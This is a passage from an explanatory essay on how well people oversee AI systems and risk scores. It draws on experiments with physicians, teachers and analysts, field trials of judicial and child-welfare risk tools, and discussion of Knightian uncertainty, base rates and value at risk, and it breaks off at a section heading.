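In these experiments, the machine's errors were scattered among correct answers. An overseer may also have to notice that a machine has broken down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 participants whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

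The participants listened to 40 recorded heartbeats through headphones, looked at two visualisations of each sound, and classified it as normal or abnormal. They could replay a recording as often as they liked. The researchers told them that an AI system would help and had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but the researchers had set its recommendations by hand. The AI was right on 90 percent of the first ten sounds, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten, and none of the last ten. Half the sounds in each block were abnormal, and a pilot study had made the blocks about equally difficult. In the final block, the researchers added another clue by pairing each sound with the visualisation of a different recording.

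They also tested a common proposal for preventing automation bias, making people judge for themselves before they see the machine's answer. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation first. The other half classified the sound and rated their confidence before seeing the recommendation, and could then change their answer.

Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Initial answers from the people who judged first were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so the sounds hadn't become harder.

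| | Judged first (24 people) | Saw the AI first (24 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct in the last block | 52.1% | 64.6% |
| Reported the decline unprompted | 3 | 3 |
| Reported it when asked about changes | 8 | 10 |

Judging first didn't improve accuracy overall, although Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that it would. In the last block, the group that judged first did worse by little more than one sound in ten. Some of that difference may be chance, because each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely.

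The last block shows that the people who judged first were able to do better but deferred to the AI. The AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so whenever someone changed an answer to match the AI, they gave up a correct diagnosis.

Their loss of confidence may help to explain this. Their confidence in their first judgments fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though those judgments were as good as ever. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's claimed accuracy of 96 percent led people to doubt themselves first.

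On any single sound, giving way was fairly reasonable. Suppose a physician is right 80 percent of the time and believes that the AI is right 96 percent of the time. If they disagree, and their errors are independent, the odds that the AI is the one who is right are:

(0.96 × 0.20) ÷ (0.04 × 0.80) = 6

At six to one, the physician should defer to the AI. The same figures imply that the two will disagree on only about 2 sounds in 10. That rises to about 8 in 10 once the AI is always wrong. The breakdown therefore showed in the number of disagreements, which people can easily overlook when they consider one case at a time. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect this kind of failure than a doctor with a patient waiting, because they can monitor many cases at once.

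They also propose two standards for successful oversight. People with AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. The participants never met both standards in the same block. In the first block, they were less accurate than the AI. In the other three, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than the unaided first answers.

### Teachers and a harsh grade

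Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, used a task that takes almost no skill, unlike deciding whether a heartbeat is abnormal. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers and a list stating whether each answer was correct. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given this mark and others that an AI had. In one version of the exercise, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was harsh. In the other, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was lenient. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

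| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh by 3 points | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient by 3 points | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the harsh mark left the teachers 0.3 points (22 percent) further from the fair mark when it came from an AI. The source made no clear difference for the lenient mark.

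The extra deference to the AI is small compared with the error under either label. Teachers could have worked out the correct mark by counting ticks, but they ended up well over a point away from it, whoever had supposedly suggested the 5. Some of this error may be deliberate, since a teacher may not want to give any student 2 out of 10. No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so it is unclear how much of the error the suggestion caused.

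The effect of the AI label appeared among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It was close to zero among the others, although the differences between some of these groups are uncertain. People who are comfortable with technology may therefore not make the best overseers.

Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to a belief that an AI that marks harshly must be competent. I doubt this, because the teachers rated human graders as more able than AI graders in both versions, and they gave these ratings only after choosing their marks.

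### Adopting the machine's opinion

Many professional decisions can't be checked against a known right answer. Experts in statistics, for example, often have to choose between two reasonable methods. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested how far such experts defer to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps with little instruction between them. The study was published in October 2026 by Anthropic, the AI company that made the agent.

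In Turner's (2026) *AI advice and expert judgment*, fifty professional analysts spent about an hour estimating whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative. They had to make four choices about method, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and then recommend whether to expand the programme or end it. For each decision, a random draw with even odds determined which option an AI agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for that option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

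On the four choices of method, the analysts took the agent's side 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. When analysts had already taken a side, an agent that favoured the other side raised the chance that they would switch by 53 percentage points. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance. But its preferences about method alone predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

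Both options were defensible, so these results don't show that the analysts missed errors. Someone with no strong view loses little by taking a sensible suggestion. The results are more worrying for anyone who relies on a reviewer's written reasons. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent at all. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. An officer who types a reason for confirming a risk score could likewise be repeating the system's reasoning while sincerely believing it to be their own.

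The study was small, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started. A difference as large as 86 percent versus 50 percent is unlikely to depend on that.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

These experiments are good at isolating causes. Because participants are randomly assigned to see different recommendations, a difference between the groups must come from the recommendation or from luck. The experiments are weaker evidence of how well a particular professional does a particular job, and the things they leave out don't all bias the results in the same direction.

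Real overseers often have information that the machine lacks. The heart-sound participants could not see the patient or any other test results. A doctor might notice that a patient with a "normal" heartbeat is grey and out of breath, and a police officer might hear fear in a victim's voice. In signal detection terms, such evidence increases the ability to discriminate, which made the largest difference in the invented police example. An experiment that gives people no more information than the machine has leaves out one of the main reasons for human oversight.

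Errors are also far more common in these experiments than in most working systems. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of 50 suggestions wrong, and Goulas and colleagues made every mark wrong. People check less when errors are rare, and fatigue and time pressure would probably make review harder. Reviewers in a busy office may therefore do worse than the laboratory results suggest, at least when they have no extra information.

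The effect of real stakes is harder to predict. Wrong answers in the experiment left no heart patient untreated, and the Greek teachers' reward for taking part was a 50-cent donation to charity. Professionals who answer for the result may check more carefully. But they may also object only when it is safe for them. For example, they may raise scores readily but rarely lower them, because an officer who lowers a score before an assault will have to explain it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which tested non-experts on a simulated medical task, found no evidence that the kind of error an AI made affected whether people followed it. It suggests that these participants may not have cared whether an error was a miss or a false alarm, whereas physicians usually do.

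The choice of participants also matters. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, online workers gained less from AI than other people did, so experiments that rely on them may underestimate professionals. In the heart-sound trial, however, experience made no difference to the results. None of these studies followed people for years in the same job, where they might learn which kinds of score tend to be wrong if someone told them how their cases turned out. Evidence on that has to come from courts and child-welfare offices, where judges and caseworkers use risk scores on real cases.

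## What do judges and caseworkers do with risk scores in real cases?

Judges in American courts often override risk scores. In one study cited in *Risk Assessment as Policy*, an article on immigration detention, judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release someone and more than half of recommendations to detain. People in laboratory experiments tend to defer to scores much more. Override rates are easy to misread, though, because a judge who follows a score may have reached the same view without it, and a judge who overrides one may have information the score leaves out or may just be inconsistent. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, makes it possible to separate some of these explanations.

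### The Dane County trial

After an arrest in Dane County, a judge holds a short hearing to decide how the person will wait for trial. With a "signature bond", the person signs a promise to return to court and pays nothing. With cash bail, they must deposit money before being released.

The trial tested a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine facts, mostly about criminal history. It rates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime, each on a scale from 1 to 6, and it flags a raised risk of violence. A second formula combines these ratings with local policy and recommends either a signature bond or cash bail. The judge can ignore the recommendation.

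*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which chance determined whether the judge saw a case's risk scores. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Court staff calculated scores for every case, but they gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not steer a case into either group, because only the clerk knew which number came next.

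In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family or record. So the judge, unlike people in most of the laboratory experiments, had information that the formula lacked.

The published analyses cover 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year. They evaluate only one judge, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a paper on a later trial in child protection. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports how often this judge's decision matched the recommendation.

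| Recommendation | Judge agreed, score shown | Judge agreed, score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 543 of 613 (88.6%) | 510 of 599 (85.1%) |
| Cash bail | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | 149 of 344 (43.3%) |
| **All cases** | **716 of 948 (75.5%)** | **659 of 943 (69.9%)** |

### What an agreement rate can prove

The judge made the recommended decision in 75.5 percent of the cases where the score was shown and 69.9 percent of the cases where it was hidden (right-hand column). Seeing the score raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement was not deference to the score. The increase is probably real, since it is nearly three times its standard error of 2.0 points.

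Even the 69.9 percent is less impressive than it sounds. When the score was hidden, the judge chose signature bonds in 74.8 percent of cases, and the formula recommended them in 63.5 percent. If the two had been completely unrelated, they would still have agreed in this share of cases:

0.748 × 0.635 + 0.252 × 0.365 ≈ 0.57

When one answer is usually obvious, officers and a computer will often agree even if the computer has no influence. Spanish police accept about 95 percent of the scores that a computer gives them in domestic violence cases. If they would have chosen the same rating 93 percent of the time on their own, the scores hardly influence them, but if they would have done so only 60 percent of the time, the scores influence them a great deal. Only a comparison with officers who can't see the score would show how large the influence is.

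Such a comparison also gives a rough measure of deference. In Dane County, the judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30.1 percent of cases when it was hidden. Showing it reduced that rate by 5.6 percentage points, or a little under a fifth. This is a net figure, because the judge may also have moved away from the recommendation in some cases. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the judge evidently deferred much less than the statistical analysts who worked with an AI agent.

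The score changed which people had to pay bail but had almost no effect on how many did. The judge granted 705 signature bonds in each group.

### Did the score improve the judge's decisions?

In this setting, a miss occurs when a judge gives a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime. A false alarm occurs when a judge sets cash bail for someone who would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond. Nobody can count the false alarms directly, because these people never received a signature bond.

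The random assignment provides a way around this because, apart from chance, the same share of people in both groups would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The judge either gives such a person a signature bond, which is correct, or demands bail, which is a false alarm. So if the judge correctly releases one more person in every hundred after seeing the score, there must be one fewer false alarm in every hundred. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in errors between the groups, even though the total in each group remains unknown.

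Imai and colleagues give the necessary counts. With the score hidden, 211 of 943 people (22.38 percent) received a signature bond and committed a new crime, and 494 (52.39 percent) received one and did not. With the score shown, the figures were 202 of 948 (21.31 percent) and 503 (53.06 percent). The change in the error rate, in percentage points, is the change in misses minus the change in correct releases:

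(21.31 − 22.38) − (53.06 − 52.39) ≈ −1.7

That would be 17 fewer errors in every 1,000 hearings. However, with groups of this size, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points in either direction. In the journal version of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) used slightly updated data and a more elaborate method. They also found no significant change, either overall or among men, women, white people or non-white people. The trial makes a large improvement unlikely, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

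*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results of the trial, which ran for about two and a half years. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 percent received a signature bond when the score was available, compared with 58 percent when it wasn't. These decisions moved clearly towards the recommendations. Across all the cases in the trial, however, 28 percent involved a new crime when the score was available and 27 percent when it wasn't, a difference that is probably due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't change detectably either.

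Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score may have been poor at separating risky people from safe ones in this county, and bail may have had little effect on what people did. They estimate that only about 5 percent of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not under cash bail, while the rest would act the same under either. If this is right, even a perfect score and a perfect judge could have changed the outcome for only that 5 percent.

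### The judge against the formula

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the formula's recommendations had taken effect automatically. When the judge granted a signature bond against the formula's recommendation, the person's later behaviour shows which of the two was right. When the judge demanded bail and the formula had recommended a signature bond, nobody knows what the person would have done without bail, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results the formula could have had in those cases.

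On its own, the formula would have produced substantially more false alarms (needless bail) than the judge, with no clear difference in misses. The judge did better than the formula if one needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one miss. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive, but none of the weightings the researchers tried favoured the formula. They also had Llama 3, a language model from 2024, decide the same cases from the facts used for the score, and it too was harsher than the judge. Llama 3 is far behind current models, so this result is weak evidence of what AI could do now.

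These results support keeping a judge in the loop in Dane County, though they don't prove that the judge was good at spotting bad scores. The formula recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, and the judge demanded it in about 25 percent. The judge could therefore have done better partly because of a more lenient threshold, which the county could build into the formula. When Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed the overrides separately, they found that these were not necessarily correct.

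Judges look worse in other research. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of studies on risk scores in courts, describes a comparison by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) between bail judges and a machine-learning algorithm. The judges released people with a predicted risk of 75 percent nearly as often as people with a predicted risk of 48 percent. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so high-risk people arrested for something minor were especially likely to be released. In simulations, the algorithm could have cut crime, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. The Dane County formula is much simpler than this algorithm, so whether judges do better than an algorithm depends greatly on which one they are compared with.

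### Overrides that are not about risk

Virginia gave judges a risk score at sentencing and a recommendation on whether to divert the person from prison. The policy was meant to keep low-risk people out of prison. Judges overrode 57 percent of the recommendations for diversion and 27 percent of those against it, according to *Risk Assessment as Policy*.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that Virginia's judges changed their sentences in response to the score, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. The 2019 version of the paper reported a consistent pattern in how judges departed from the advice, with leniency for young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence because they consider young people less to blame.

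A judge can therefore accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that prison would be unjust. If the judge spares him prison for that reason and he reoffends, the override counts as an added error in a simple count of corrected and added errors, even though the judge agreed with the score and thought something other than risk should determine the sentence. Override rates therefore combine disagreements about how dangerous someone is with disagreements about what should happen to them.

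Judges sometimes also depart from risk scores for less defensible reasons. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in Virginia were more lenient than the score advised towards some people because of their marital status or employment. Black defendants received longer sentences than the score suggested, which may reflect bias.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice on diversion. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The legislature wanted fewer low-risk people in prison, so the judges' discretion partly defeated the policy.

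The influence of the Virginia score also faded over time, as it did in a large Texas county that switched overnight to using risk scores in bail decisions. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compared cases just before and just after the change. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, but the effect lasted no longer than two months. People in the flight simulator experiments checked the computer less as the session went on, whereas these judges seem to have returned to their old habits. They may have found the scores uninformative or stopped reading them, and in either case complacency would not be the main worry.

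### Which judges improve on the algorithm?

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared judges who override the same algorithm. Courts in their study assigned bail cases at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants over many cases. If one judge's overrides turn out better than another's, the difference is likely due to the judge rather than the caseload.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount that a minority of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. To find out why, Angelova and colleagues went through the case reports and collected facts that the algorithm had not used, such as home address and aggravating circumstances. These facts helped predict the decisions of the successful judges but not of the others.

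The successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. Both groups had extra information, but the successful judges seem to have been better at recognising which of it mattered. However, 62 judges are too few for firm conclusions about what makes a good one.

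This qualifies the idea that human oversight works because people know things the machine doesn't. An out-of-state address is easy to notice and sounds relevant to whether someone will come back to court. A judge who acts on it makes worse decisions, even though they are using outside knowledge as advocates of human oversight would hope.

### When the scores are wrong

Unlike these court studies, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined scores that were known to be wrong. Workers on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some of the scores. The study compared the scores that workers had seen with the scores they should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation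 when the score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval.

An agreement rate could not have shown this. If the workers had been overriding scores at random, they would have followed right and wrong scores equally often. In the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, physicians kept deferring to an AI that had broken down. They had only the sounds and their visualisations, while the hotline workers had the caller's account and the family's records. The study suggests that the workers had some ability to detect errors, but they still followed some of the wrong scores, so it does not show that they could make a faulty system safe.

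### The child-protection trial in Colorado

The strongest field evidence in favour of combining people with risk scores comes from Grimon and Mills. Their trial ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate, and they could investigate only about 30 percent of the reports. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the child's predicted risk of entering foster care within two years. Teams were free to ignore the score, but their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

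The score summarised the family's history with the agency. The workers could look up nearly all of this information themselves, but the algorithm did not use the new allegation. For instance, a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse might get a low score, and state law would still require an investigation.

Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records. Children whose cases came with a risk score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six types of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, and the number of children in the worst 1 percent on this index fell by 60 percent. The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall.

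They did this by shifting investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm, whatever their score, without investigating more of the children with high scores. The notes suggest this happened because teams already had a summary of the history and so talked more about family structure and recent changes. The gains were largest in complicated cases. An evaluator who checked only whether workers followed the score more often might have concluded that the score made hardly any difference.

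The score may also have corrected a human bias. Without it, teams investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children with similar levels of risk. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, with no clear sign that this led to more harm. Only about 4 percent of the children were Black, so this finding is less certain.

The main result also calls for some caution. The fall in the index is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). Grimon and Mills registered the six hospital measures in advance, but not the method of combining them or the analysis of the worst 1 percent. Hospital visits are also an indirect measure of maltreatment. The law didn't allow the score to decide by itself, so the claim that teams with the score would outperform the algorithm alone comes from simulations, not the trial.

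A similar trial at another agency can't confirm the result because it was disrupted by the pandemic and was too small to detect effects on the children. Grimon and Mills report that in that trial, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) found slightly shorter discussions and some change in which families the agency investigated.

Even so, the Colorado result fits the pattern in the experiments collected by Vaccaro and colleagues, where combinations of people and algorithms did best when the people brought an advantage of their own. The workers knew about the new allegation and had been told exactly what the score left out. The Dane County judge also had outside information, but the bail decision may have had little power to prevent harm. An investigation can lead to a child's removal from a dangerous home, so choosing better which families to investigate can prevent more harm.

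### Do courts rely on scores too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence from courts "does not suggest over-reliance". They point to the frequent overrides, the lack of any effect on errors in Dane County, and the fading influence of the Virginia score. They think this should calm a common fear among lawyers that risk scores cause automation bias.

This seems a fair description of the American judges in these studies, but the evidence for it is slightly weaker than the review implies. According to the review, judges who saw the Dane County score followed it 70 percent of the time, but that is the rate for cases in which the score was hidden. The rate when it was shown was 75.5 percent. The error rate could also have stayed the same even if judges wrongly gave way to the score in some cases and wrongly resisted it in others.

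A larger problem is that the conclusion may not apply widely. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that the good studies cover only a few tools, overwhelmingly in the United States, and that their own search for studies was not systematic. The tools are also fairly inaccurate. A common measure of accuracy is how often a tool gives a higher score to a person who goes on to offend or miss court than to a person who does not. Random guessing would score 50 percent, and six American pretrial tools scored between 64 and 73 percent. Judges have little reason to defer to a tool like that. They might treat a much more accurate one differently, as the physicians did when they believed that an AI was right 96 percent of the time.

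Judges are also unusually free to disagree with a risk tool. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that US immigration officers almost never overrode their tool when it recommended detention, and suggests that their lack of independence may explain this. A judge who releases someone against a tool's advice acts with the court's authority, while an officer answers to superiors who may want more people detained. Most people who review risk scores, including police officers and caseworkers, have less protection than a judge.

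## What can a risk calculation not calculate?

The Colorado social workers did well partly because they knew what their score left out. A score may omit something because the form lacked the right question, or because no records exist from which to calculate a probability. Economists have argued for a century about whether a missing probability differs from ordinary risk.

### Risk and uncertainty

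In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for situations in which people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases. They may know this by calculation, as with a fair die, or from records, as with fires. A champagne producer can't tell which bottles will burst, but if about the same share bursts every year, the loss is a regular cost, like wages. Insurance turns fire losses into a regular cost too, by pooling many buildings.

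Knight reserved the word "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can only estimate the result, and there are too few similar decisions to show how often such estimates are wrong. The manufacturer may feel 80 percent sure, but Knight considered it "fatally misleading" to treat that feeling as an objective probability.

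Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, used examples to distinguish uncertainty from calculable risk. He did not count roulette as uncertain, and he considered life expectancy only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. The prospect of a European war was uncertain, and so was the price of copper in twenty years' time. "We simply do not know," he wrote of such matters. But people still have to act, so Keynes thought they behave as if they had done the calculation, partly by assuming that the present is a better guide to the future than experience has shown it to be.

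By this standard, most risk scores deal with risk. The invented police form, for example, rests on several thousand old cases. But Knight thought the difference was one of degree, because nothing is completely unique and people can always group cases if they accept a loose enough resemblance. A police force could score a new kind of threat from a few vaguely similar cases, and the number would look just like one based on thousands of close matches.

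### Does every doubt have a number?

Many economists came to reject the distinction. Their argument goes back to Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, who proposed to measure how strongly people believe something by how they would act on it. A traveller at a crossroads thinks he knows the right road, and then sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The surer he is, the less far he will walk to check. Let *r* be the value to him of reaching the right place, *w* the value of reaching the wrong one, and *f*(*d*) the trouble of walking the greatest distance he would accept. His degree of belief is:

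*p* = 1 − *f*(*d*) ÷ (*r* − *w*)

The trouble a traveller would take to ask the way shows how sure he is of his route. If the right place is worth 10 units to him, the wrong one is worth nothing, and he would accept at most 2 units of trouble to ask, he is 80 percent sure. In principle, the same method gives a probability for anything, including a war. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* points out that, on this view, risk and uncertainty are indistinguishable.

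In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economist John Kay describes a further argument that people whose choices don't fit a consistent set of probabilities are open to a "Dutch book", a series of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Milton Friedman wrote that he did not believe Knight's distinction was valid, because we may treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a probability.

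However, people do not always behave that way. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A player wins $100 by drawing the colour they bet on. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the urn with the known mixture. If this preference reflected probabilities, both red and black would be more likely in the known urn than in the unknown one. That is impossible, because the two probabilities add up to 100 percent in each urn. Ellsberg collected these answers informally, but he cited a nearly identical experiment that supported them. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) calls such behaviour ubiquitous in the real world.

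Ellsberg's urns show how people choose, but a follower of Ramsey can reply that they ought to choose differently. Kay rejects that reply too. He thinks rational people refuse to bet on most things, and that the sensible response to uncertainty is usually "I don't know".

An officer who must decide tonight whether to send a patrol has to act even if she doesn't know the odds, and her decision implies some estimate of them. Knight conceded that in a single decision it makes no practical difference whether an uncertainty is measurable. But it matters to someone who has to check the number. If "40 percent" summarises 100 old cases, a reviewer can look them up and test the figure against new ones. If it expresses how sure an expert felt, the reviewer can only ask how good that expert's past judgments were.

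### Five gaps in a score

Even a score based on thousands of cases has gaps, most obviously when no question on the form covers a relevant fact. Suppose a victim tells the officer that the man has started waiting outside her workplace. None of the six questions covers this, so the total stays at 7 and the band stays "medium". The questionnaire that Spanish police use in domestic violence cases is much longer, but it can't cover everything either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a judge in court may see remorse or a gang tattoo that is not in the data.

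A risk calculation is also limited when the records contain only a substitute for the outcome that matters. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but tools predict rearrest, a new conviction or a missed court date. Suppose that 30 percent of the people released in each of two districts commit another crime. Police in one district arrest half of them, and police in the other arrest a fifth. The rearrest rates are 15 percent and 6 percent, so a tool that uses the district as a factor will rate people in the first as two and a half times as risky. Checking the tool against later arrests won't reveal the mistake, because its predictions of arrest are correct.

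Some outcomes never enter the records. Suppose 100 defendants have identical criminal records, and 40 of them make threats in the courtroom. The judge jails those 40 and releases the other 60, of whom 6 commit a crime. An analyst who has only the written records will conclude that people with this record have a 10 percent risk. But if half of the 40 would also have committed a crime if released, the true figure for the whole group is 26 percent. A county that relied on the analyst's figure and released everyone with this record would get 26 crimes per 100 people instead of the 10 it expected. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) face the same problem in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, where they try to measure whether bail algorithms discriminate. Successful protection distorts records in a similar way. If daily patrols prevent an assault, the files show only that nothing happened.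 Military estimates of civilian deaths have a related weakness if nobody counts the dead after a strike.

People can also misread a score by mistaking a fact about a group for a fact about one person. In the police example, "high" means that about 40 in every 100 such cases are followed by another assault, not that the man in front of the officer is "40 percent dangerous". Knight made this point about fire. He thought that a die really has a one in six chance of landing on a six, but that nobody would confidently give a particular building a definite chance of burning on a particular day.

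The man also belongs to many groups. Perhaps 40 percent of men with his six answers attack again, compared with 55 percent of men his age and 20 percent of men with a steady job. All three figures can be correct. An analyst could look for young men with steady jobs who gave the same six answers, but if the files contain only five, that is too few to learn much from. The wider group's figure is still a sensible basis for dividing patrols among hundreds of victims, but a poor reason to disregard what one victim says about one man.

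Finally, conditions can change after the analyst has collected the data. Suppose a score gives some defendants a 30 percent chance of missing court because 30 percent of similar people missed it in the past. The court then starts sending text-message reminders, and the rate falls to 15 percent. Every answer on the form is accurate and the arithmetic is right, but the score is now twice as high as it should be. As Knight pointed out, records of past proportions can't establish that those proportions will hold in the future. Someone therefore has to judge whether anything important has changed since the data were collected.

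### An accurate test for a rare event

Even a calculation with none of these gaps can give an overseer very little useful information. Suppose a government screens a million people for some rare danger, such as planning a violent attack, and 0.03 percent of them, or 300 people, are dangerous. The test correctly flags 90 percent of the dangerous people (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90 percent of the others (its specificity).

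| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Not dangerous | 99,970 | 899,730 | 999,700 |
| **All** | **100,240** | **899,760** | **1,000,000** |

The share of flagged people who are dangerous is:

270 ÷ 100,240 ≈ 0.27%

The test has some value, since a flagged person is nine times as likely to be dangerous as the average person. But there are about 370 false alarms for every true one. A reviewer who examines 370 randomly chosen flagged people has more than a one-in-three chance of finding nobody dangerous. At five minutes per file, reviewing all the flags would take one person more than 8,000 hours, or four to five years of full-time work.

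This test is 90 percent accurate, meaning that it classifies 90 percent of people correctly. But a test that cleared everyone would be 99.97 percent accurate and would find nobody. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a similar warning about tools that predict reoffending. For half of its flags to be correct, this test would need to clear about 99.97 percent of the harmless people instead of 90 percent.

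A second check helps if it draws on different evidence. Suppose a reviewer is also 90 percent sensitive and 90 percent specific, and makes errors unrelated to those of the test. The reviewer would confirm the flags on 243 dangerous people and 9,997 harmless ones, so about 2.4 percent of the confirmed flags would be correct. If the reviewer just rereads the data that produced the flag, the reviewer and the test will tend to make the same errors, and the improvement will be smaller.

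Rarity also makes the test's accuracy hard to establish. A random trial on 20,000 people would include about six dangerous people. If the test caught five of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anything from 36 percent to more than 99 percent. The developer could add known cases from elsewhere, but would then have to assume that these cases resemble the ones the government is looking for.

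### The size of the worst losses

The figures so far concern how often something happens. Banks also have to worry about how bad it will be, and from the 1990s many of them summarised this danger with a measure called value at risk. If a bank has a one-day value at risk of 10 million dollars at the 99 percent level, it expects to lose more than 10 million on only 1 trading day in 100, but the measure doesn't show how much more.

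Two portfolios could both have this value at risk, one holding ordinary shares and the other earning small, steady fees by insuring other investors against a collapse in house prices.

| | Ordinary shares | Insurance against a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Loss exceeded on 1% of days (value at risk) | 10 million | 10 million |
| Average loss on those days | 12 million | 500 million |
| Average loss on the worst 2.5% of days | 10.8 million | 206 million |

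The last row assumes that both portfolios lose 10 million on each of the other days in the worst 2.5 percent. A manager who saw only the top row would consider the portfolios equally risky, although a few bad days with the second could ruin the bank.

Banks usually estimated value at risk from recent market prices, which before 2007 came from a fairly calm period. In August 2007, David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told the *Financial Times* that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If daily results followed a bell curve, even a loss of 8 standard deviations would occur about once in six trillion years, so the bell curve, or the calm data behind it, was probably wrong. As the mortgage crisis spread, large banks lost more than their value at risk on far more than 1 day in 100, and the losses often exceeded the capital that regulators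 required them to hold against their trading. The banks also had little in reserve. According to Kay, they had returned "surplus" capital to their shareholders in the decades before the crisis, when people saw spare capacity as inefficient.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, responded in 2009 by requiring an additional calculation based on a year of severe market stress. In 2016 it decided to replace value at risk in its capital rules with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5 percent of days. Banks would still use value at risk to test their models against daily results. Countries have been slow to apply the change, and the European Union and Britain postponed it to 2027 or later.

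Expected shortfall, in the bottom row of the table, clearly separates the two portfolios. But the 206 million appears only if the bank's records already include a collapse in house prices or someone has assumed that one could happen. Without either, the two portfolios can again look much alike. A better formula therefore takes very large losses into account but does not remove uncertainty in Knight's sense.

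### An incomplete calculation against a judge

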